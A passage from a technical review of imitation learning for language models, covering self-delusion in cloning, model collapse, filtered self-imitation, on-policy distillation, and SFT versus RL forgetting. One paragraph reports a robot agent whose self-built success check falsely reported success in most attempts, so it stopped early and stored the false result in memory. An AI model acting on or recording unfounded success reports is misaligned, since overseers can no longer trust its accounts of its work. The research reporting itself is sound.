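Larger models repeat themselves too, but a record of an action can also discourage repeating it. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) found that agents choosing one step at a time made at least one identical repeat call in 30% to 45% of tasks on two question-answering benchmarks. Planning the whole sequence first cut this to 1.9% on one and 5.9% on the other. In *DeLoop* (2026), Qwen3-8B repeated an action 29.0% of the time when a note stated what the action would return, but 16.5% of the time when the history showed that the model had already run it. The rate was 4.9% right after the action, and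 the record discouraged repetition less as the history grew.

In the adding task, the total exists only in the history, so correcting the history fully corrects the mistake. An agent's mistake may also have changed something outside the history, such as a database or a booking. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents that had entered a wrong value in a plan and let GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over. These models got 66% of the remaining entries right when they received a note with the correct value and a statement that the entry was wrong, compared with 51% when the note was empty. Rewriting the history as if the agent had entered the correct value lowered this share from 50% to 44%, since the plan still contained the error. The two edits differ in truthfulness but also in other ways, such as who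 appears to be speaking, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

Agents repair some errors without help. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered from an average of 71.9% of their errors in successful attempts, compared with 37.8% in unsuccessful ones. After recovering from one error, they recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of those of a different type. So the decay formula can underestimate success because it leaves out repair, or overestimate it because one error can make the next more likely.

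### Mistaking one's own choice for evidence

Sinha and colleagues' models had all the information they needed, but a clone often has less than its demonstrator did. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that this missing information can mislead even a perfect predictor.

In an example from Ortega and colleagues, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns that the expert opens each box equally often and always finds a prize. These predictions are correct for the expert. But if the model chooses a box by imitating the expert, it picks one at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is 50%. The model treats its own guess as if someone who knew the answer had made it, an error that Ortega and colleagues call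 a self-delusion.

Language models can make the same error in many situations. People who state an obscure novelist's date of birth have usually looked it up, so a date stated in human text is good evidence of the true one. When a model guesses the date, its own statement is not such evidence, but the model may continue the text as though it were.

Ortega and colleagues also give a version with repeated choices. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time, and the others each pay out 25% of the time. The expert knows which machine is best and picks it 60% of the time, and picks each of the others 10% of the time. The imitator doesn't know which is best, so it starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best. It happens to pick machine 3. The table shows the probability it should then give to machine 3 being the best, calculated from their figures.

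| | Own choice counted as evidence | Own choice not counted |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the result | 60% | 20% |
| After a payout | 82% | 43% |
| After no payout | 33% | 8% |

When the imitator counts its own choice as evidence, its estimate that machine 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33% even after a loss. The imitator settled on a wrong machine in two of the paper's three sample runs of this kind. In three runs where it did not count its choices, it mostly played the best machine by the end.

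The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, a term from the theory of causation for something set from outside. An intervention affects what happens next but carries no information about hidden facts that came before it. In symbols, with θ for the hidden fact and a for the action,

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

The model can still learn from the result of its action.

A model can be trained not to treat its own actions as evidence about a hidden fact that the expert knows. The model samples an action, which is added to the history, and an expert who knows the fact labels that step with the right action. DAgger collects data in much the same way, but for a different reason. Its advantage over plain cloning can shrink with enough data and a large enough network, whereas a hidden fact misleads the clone however much data it has. Ortega and colleagues considered it an open problem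 to train a model this way from recordings alone, because a recording can't show what the expert would have done after a different action. They expect the problem to be small when the user's messages or other observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

### Training on one's own output

The mistakes described so far last only as long as one conversation or task. If a developer then trains a model on text that it or an earlier model wrote, the mistakes can become permanent. Ortega and colleagues warned that relearning from such text would only confirm the model's delusions.

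Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term model collapse for the decline that can follow when each generation of a model learns from the previous one's output. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes their simplest case, a bell curve repeatedly fitted to samples from the previous fit. Its variance shrinks towards zero, until every sample is the same number.

With 100 samples per generation, the standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is on average 99% of the previous generation's. On average, 37% of the original variance remains after 100 generations, and less than 1% remains after 500. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse mainly to this gradual loss of information about the real data, and says that biased estimates, such as the maximum-likelihood variance, speed it up.

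Rare things disappear first. For example, a word that makes up one token in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 tokens. If it is absent, a model that only counted the words in that sample would never produce it, and neither would later models trained on its output.

This assumes that each generation's output replaces the earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse did not occur when developers kept the original data and added each generation's output. If every batch is the same size, only a tenth of the text in the tenth such dataset is real, but the dataset still contains the rare word.

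Later work is less reassuring. *A Closer Look* cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that accumulating synthetic data can leave a model worse than one trained on real data alone. Researchers disagree partly because they use "model collapse" in different senses. Keeping the original data can stop a model from getting steadily worse but still leave it somewhat worse than if it had never seen synthetic text. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) stresses that the share of real data has to stay high enough.

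### Copying only the outputs that pass a check

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. In filtered self-imitation, the model attempts a task many times, a program or judge discards the failures, and the model trains on the rest with the ordinary cloning loss. DeepSeek used filtered samples of R1-Zero's reasoning this way when building R1.

Checking a model's answers adds information that its raw output lacks. If a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, and a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, 89% of the accepted answers are right. A model that imitated them perfectly would raise its success rate on that problem from 30% to 89%. If the checker instead accepted 60% of wrong answers, the success rate would rise only to 40%.

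Filtering doesn't prevent the loss of variety. Ten attempts at an easy problem might yield nine accepted answers, while ten at a hard one yield one or none, so easy problems dominate the training data unless the developer limits how many answers to keep for each problem. Arbuzov and colleagues cite work by Costello and colleagues in which repeated self-training improved a model's accuracy on single attempts, while the benefit of taking a majority vote over several attempts fell. One would expect that fall if the attempts had become more alike.

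A checker that tests only the final answer also accepts bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. But it also keeps solutions in which the model made a mistake and then corrected it. These give the model examples of recovery, which Pomerleau had to create artificially for his van. Von Recum and colleagues suggest adding such examples to the training data.

A faulty check can do more harm than having no check. *SEAR* (2026) describes a robot agent that had to build its own test of whether it had placed an object correctly. The agent calibrated the test on 16 attempts, including only three failures, none of which involved any movement. The test later reported success in 699 attempts and was wrong in about 91% of them. Because the agent stopped whenever the test reported success, it ended 637 attempts without trying another grasp. It also saved the test's result in its memory as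 a fact, which carried over to every later session. That run scored 4.6%, while two runs with the same setup but without this test scored 15.5% and 23.6%. Runs with identical setups often differ widely, so the test may not explain the whole gap.

The SEAR agent reused its lessons as notes, without changing the model's weights. In *S3Gym*, Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained models on the models' own attempts at games, and the results were unstable. They concluded that such agents need better judgement of their own attempts and better filtering, not just more experience.

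## Small language models corrected on text they wrote themselves

Recorded demonstrations lack corrections for the mistakes a language model makes in its own text, but another model can supply them through on-policy distillation. Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, usually larger model, the teacher. "On-policy" means that the student trains on text it wrote itself. The teacher reads that text and gives a probability to each possible next token, and the student trains to match those probabilities.

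### A label for every token

One round of training has four steps:

1. The student answers a prompt, sampling one token at a time.
2. The teacher processes the prompt and the student's answer in a single pass. At each position it gives a probability to every possible next token, given the student's text up to that point.
3. The computer compares these probabilities with the student's own.
4. Training changes the student's weights to reduce the difference, and the updated student answers new prompts.

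Suppose the student has written "fish and". If the teacher gives "chips" a probability of 0.8 and the student gives it only 0.1, training raises the student's probability.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, treated on-policy distillation as imitation learning with an interactive expert that labels the learner's own attempts, as in DAgger. The expert here is a teacher model, so fatigue isn't a problem, and the worst a half-trained policy can produce is bad text. The teacher also gives a probability for every possible next token instead of choosing one. If "chips" and "peas" are both good continuations, its probabilities show both, whereas a DAgger label would give only one. Unlike DAgger, which keeps all its old data, on-policy distillation usually trains on new text in each round.

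A driver who labels a view from the edge of the road steers back to the middle, but a teacher model predicts how the text would continue, so it may continue the student's mistake. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) gives an example in which a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and missed that the ice would melt. The teacher, which answers the question correctly on its own, gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, which is where the correction was useful. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer followed from what the student had already written.

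The student must also write well enough for corrections to be useful, so Agarwal and colleagues started with students already fine-tuned on demonstrations. Cloning is therefore the first stage here too.

### Covering every good move or choosing one

A small student often can't match its teacher exactly, so the result depends on how training measures the difference. The KL divergence has two directions:

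forward KL = sum of teacher's probability × log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

reverse KL = sum of student's probability × log(student's probability / teacher's probability)

Suppose the teacher gives three moves probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, so the first two are good and the third is bad, and the student can represent only the two policies in the table. Lower scores are better.

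| Student's policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads evenly: 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Commits to one good move: 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.63 |

Forward KL averages over the teacher's moves. The committed student nearly rules out a move that the teacher makes half the time, which adds 1.91 to its score. The spreading student therefore has the lower forward KL, even though it plays the bad move a third of the time. Reverse KL averages over the student's moves, so the bad move adds 0.94 to the spreading student's score, and the committed student's is slightly lower. If the teacher made the bad move with a probability of only 0.001, the spreading student's reverse KL would rise to 1.67, but its forward KL only to 0.40.

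The cloning loss corresponds to forward KL, and the penalty that keeps an RLHF model near its clone is a reverse KL.

The choice of direction does not depend on who writes the text. The teacher gives a full distribution at every position, so training can use either direction on the student's text or on recorded text.

### Students of a three-billion-parameter teacher

Agarwal and colleagues tested these choices with T5, a family of language models from Google, on summarising news articles, translating English into German and solving school mathematics problems. The teacher had about 3 billion parameters, and the students had 77 million, 250 million and 800 million. Averaged over the three student sizes, training on their own text improved the students 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods did for summarising, 1.7 times as much for translation and 1.9 times as much for mathematics.

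The smallest student did better when trained on its own text, with 5% of the news articles and no human summaries, than when trained by ordinary distillation on all the articles and their human summaries. In mathematics, training only on the student's own solutions worked better than training on recorded solutions or on a mixture of the two.

The best direction of KL varied more. Forward KL worked well on mathematics, while reverse KL did much better for training a student to follow many kinds of instruction. On summaries, moving from forward towards reverse KL improved quality when the student sampled at a temperature of 1, but made its outputs less varied. The quality differences shrank at lower temperatures. Gains on broad tests were modest. Accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, rose by about one percentage point, although the teacher was 17 points ahead of the student.

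Distillation does not penalize a student for copying its teacher's faults. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a reward, scored by another model, for summaries that followed from the article. The student's summaries became more factually consistent than the teacher's, and their overall quality still improved.

### The price of ten percentage points

Thinking Machines Lab estimated how much compute on-policy distillation, further cloning and reinforcement learning would each need to raise a student model's score on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, from 60% to 70%. The student was Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, which had reached 60% after fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts with answers from a larger reasoning model.

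The training used a simple form of reverse KL. For each token the student wrote, the reward was

reward = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

A token earns −2.3 if the student gave it a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05. It earns 1.1 if the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gave it 0.6. Training ignores a token's effect on later tokens because accounting for that effect brought no improvement in practice.

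The table shows the extra computation after the first 400,000 prompts, in units of 10²⁰ operations.

| Further training | Score | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, up to 2 million prompts | about 70% (extrapolated) | 34 | 15 |
| On-policy distillation | 70% | 0.84 | 0.82 |

If the demonstrations already exist, fine-tuning uses only the student's 15 units of compute, about nine times the 1.66 for distillation. If a teacher has to write them, fine-tuning uses about 30 times as much as distillation. Both methods also need the first round of fine-tuning, and including it lowers these ratios to between 3 and 4.5. The fine-tuning figure assumes that the trend up to 400,000 prompts continues to 2 million, an assumption Thinking Machines Lab calls optimistic.

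Qwen3's developers started from a similar clone that scored 55.0% and raised its score to 67.6% with reinforcement learning, using 17,920 hours of processor time. From the same starting point, on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 hours. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that the reinforcement learning took about as much compute as the extra fine-tuning in the table.

These comparisons leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation took little compute because someone had already trained a model with the required skill. The figures are based on a 32-billion-parameter teacher, but Thinking Machines Lab used Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size as the student, because it worked slightly better.

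A higher-scoring teacher doesn't always help. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the student and teacher need compatible ways of reasoning, and that the teacher needs abilities that the student's training didn't cover. Thinking Machines Lab adds that reverse KL mostly selects among outputs the student already produces. If the student lacks the relevant knowledge, fine-tuning has to supply it first.

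### A teacher that has seen the answer

A developer without a suitable teacher model can use the student as its own teacher. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use one model in both roles. The student sees only a question, while the teacher also sees a demonstrated answer and an instruction to write a response of its own. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for that text towards the teacher's.

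The teacher therefore has information that the student lacks. Ortega and colleagues showed that a student trained to imitate such a teacher can treat its own guess as evidence. They also showed that labels on the student's own actions, which self-distillation provides, avoid the problem.

In a test of choosing the right software call for a request, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded 42% of the time without a demonstration and 100% of the time with one. The demonstration contained the right call, so the perfect score is unsurprising, but the reasoning was also valid in the 50 cases the researchers read. The teacher, which is the model given a demonstration, also stayed closer to the original model than an ordinary clone of the demonstrations did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

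This closeness matters when the demonstrations are shorter than the model's usual answers. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, on medical questions with demonstrations that left out the reasoning. Fine-tuning reduced accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and cut the average answer from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7% with 4,180 tokens. The fine-tuned model learned to leave out working that it needed, which is the problem Christiano warned about with imitating a person who does sums in their head.

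The researchers also taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its pretraining. "Indirect questions" are ones that no single training answer covers, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025.

| Training | All details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
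| No training, with the right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether the gains came from the teacher or from training on the student's own text by having the same teacher write a fixed set of answers. On the software task, students trained on these answers did better than ordinary clones but worse than students trained on their own text, so the teacher and the on-policy data each explain part of the improvement.

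Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and four times as long. Its results also depend on how well the model can use an example in its prompt. On science questions, self-distillation did worse than fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better with a 7-billion one and seven points better with a 14-billion one. It also worked poorly for turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons first. Student models sometimes began with phrases such as "Based on the text" when they had been given no text, because they had learned from a teacher whose prompt included one. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this.

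These stray phrases are an example of a wider problem. The blogger nrehiew points out in *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* that a large difference between the two roles may reflect style rather than anything important to the task. A checked answer carries much less information, but it is less biased. *iSDFT* (2026) treats fully matching the teacher as an extreme choice that favours learning the new task as much as possible. Besides demonstrations, researchers have given the teacher worked solutions, reusable instructions, and feedback on the attempt it is scoring, according to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026).

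### New rules for a card game

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on fixed demonstrations with reinforcement learning (RL) when the rules change after training. In one task, a card game, the model has to make 24 from the values of four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included the new rule. In a navigation task, the commands changed from compass directions to "left" and "right".

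The team first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, then gave copies of it equal amounts of either further fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of card problems solved and the share of correct navigation steps under the new rules.

| Task | Starting model | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
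| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The pattern held when only the images changed. A model trained on black cards scored 23.6% on red cards. Reinforcement learning raised that score to 41.2%, while more fine-tuning instead lowered it to 13.7%.

Reinforcement learning's gains on the card rules were small and depended on feedback. A checking program identified errors in an answer, and the model could then try again. The score under the new rule rose by 5.99 percentage points with ten checks per problem in training, but by only 0.48 with one. Reinforcement learning also needed a suitable clone to start from. Without any fine-tuning, the model's answers were too disorganised to score, and after too much fine-tuning, reinforcement learning couldn't restore performance under the new rules.

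*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the collapse in the card game and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, and traced it to the prompts. In Sokoban, the clones had always trained with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". The researchers then told the clones to use the numbers 1 to 4 instead, but scored their answers by the old commands. The clones succeeded about as often as in training, so they could still solve the puzzle but were ignoring the new instruction. An instruction that never changes in the training data can't help predict the answer, so training doesn't teach a clone to use it.

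Varying the instruction during training largely solved this. For each Sokoban example, the team replaced the four commands with random words and explained their meanings in the prompt. For the card game, they varied the values of the face cards. To help the clones with harder puzzles, they also added demonstrations with written reasoning. With both changes, the clones matched or beat models trained by reinforcement learning.

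This shows that training on fixed demonstrations can generalise well, but it doesn't make reinforcement learning unnecessary. Lin and colleagues first trained a model by reinforcement learning on each task, then used the written reasoning from its correct answers as demonstrations, so the clones were copying the results of reinforcement learning. The clones were also trained on many versions of the rules, while Chu and colleagues' models were trained on one.

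Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, change the loss instead of the data. They multiply each token's loss by the probability the model already gives it. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the loss falls from 4.61 to 0.05, while for one at 0.9 it hardly changes. They report that models trained this way generalise better on mathematics, code and tasks with images than models trained with ordinary fine-tuning. This limits how far a surprising token can move the model, though in some demonstrations the surprising tokens may be the ones worth learning.

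*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that the experiments behind the slogan differ in important ways. Some trained clones without long written reasoning, or trained them only briefly. Many measured whether a model kept its old abilities rather than whether it applied a new one more widely.

### What a new skill erases

Forgetting is the loss of old abilities during training on something new. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured it in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that learned mathematics, science questions or software calls, and in a robot model that learned to pick up a can. The reward for reinforcement learning depended only on whether an answer or attempt was right, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared those that did equally well on the new task. Reinforcement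 learning left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, while fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task. The researchers studied this in a small network trained to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, where any digit of the right parity counted as a correct answer. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had learned earlier. The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this toy task and 71% in the language models.

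Reinforcement learning raises the probability of correct answers the model already gives, while fine-tuning moves the model towards the demonstrations, which can be further from its original policy. Suppose that for an image of an even digit, where any even answer is correct, the network answers "4" with probability 0.5, "8" with 0.2 and "9" with 0.3. The nearest policy that is always correct drops "9" and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.71 and 0.29. Its divergence from the original, averaged over its own answers, is −log 0.7 = 0.36. Reinforcement learning tends towards this policy. If the demonstrations all give "8" as the answer, a perfect clone has a divergence of −log 0.2 = 1.61.

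Demonstrations can be chosen to keep a network close to its original behaviour. When Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the labels closest to the network's original answers and cloned those, the network forgot less than with reinforcement learning. A clone of a model trained by reinforcement learning also showed the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as that model. Fixed data therefore does not by itself cause forgetting, although nobody can calculate the ideal labels for an essay.

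Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-32B to imitate its own answers, and it became worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. If a model gives two answers equal probability, a batch of ten might contain six of one and four of the other, and cloning that batch pushes the model towards giving the first answer 60% of the time. Once the model has changed, the stored answers are no longer samples from it. On-policy distillation from a copy of the original model leaves the model unchanged, because the two assign identical probabilities and every token gets a reward of zero.

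The same property can repair forgetting. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on company documents, then distilled from the original Qwen3-8B using general chat prompts.

| Training | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

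The repair restored most of the lost ability without removing the new knowledge. In tests by Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, however, a similar repair after fine-tuning recovered only part of the lost ability, while self-distillation prevented most of the loss.

### Separating the data from the signal

Reinforcement learning differs from fine-tuning in two ways. The model trains on its own outputs, and the reward also marks some outputs as wrong. *RL's Razor* separates these on science questions with four methods:

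| | Model's own current answers | Fixed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from right and wrong answers | GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning | SimPO, a method for training on comparisons |
| Learns from right answers only | 1–0 Reinforce | Fine-tuning |

1–0 Reinforce is filtered self-imitation with fresh attempts in every round. It caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while SimPO caused about as much as fine-tuning. On this task, forgetting depended on where the answers came from, and training on wrong answers as well made little difference. The result covers one small model and one kind of question.

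Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, keep the signal fixed differently, by using comparisons throughout. DPO usually trains on a fixed set of comparisons. In the on-policy version, the current model writes new pairs of answers in every round, and a judge compares them. If the original model rarely writes good answers, comparisons between its outputs contain little information about which good answer is best. Each update makes good answers more common, so the next round's comparisons are more informative.

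For a simplified type of policy, Kim and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed to reduce the error to ε grows in proportion to log(1/ε) with on-policy data. With comparisons from the original model only, it can grow in proportion to 1/ε². Reaching an error of 0.01 instead of 0.1 would then take twice as many comparisons with on-policy data, but 100 times as many with data from the original model. The proof requires large enough batches and a judge whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. On-policy DPO also did better in their experiments with language models. Kim and colleagues warn that repeated training on one AI judge's choices can lead to overfitting, a risk that doesn't arise in the same form with a fixed set of human comparisons.

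Thinking Machines Lab ran the opposite test, in which the student always wrote the text and only the training signal changed. The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics by reinforcement learning, which gives one reward per answer. They then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model, which received a reward for every token. The copy reached the teacher's score in fewer than ten updates, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and used an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. It also came close to the teacher's score when trained on 5,120 attempts at a single problem. The more detailed signal therefore greatly reduced the training needed, but in this test it depended on a teacher already trained by reinforcement learning.
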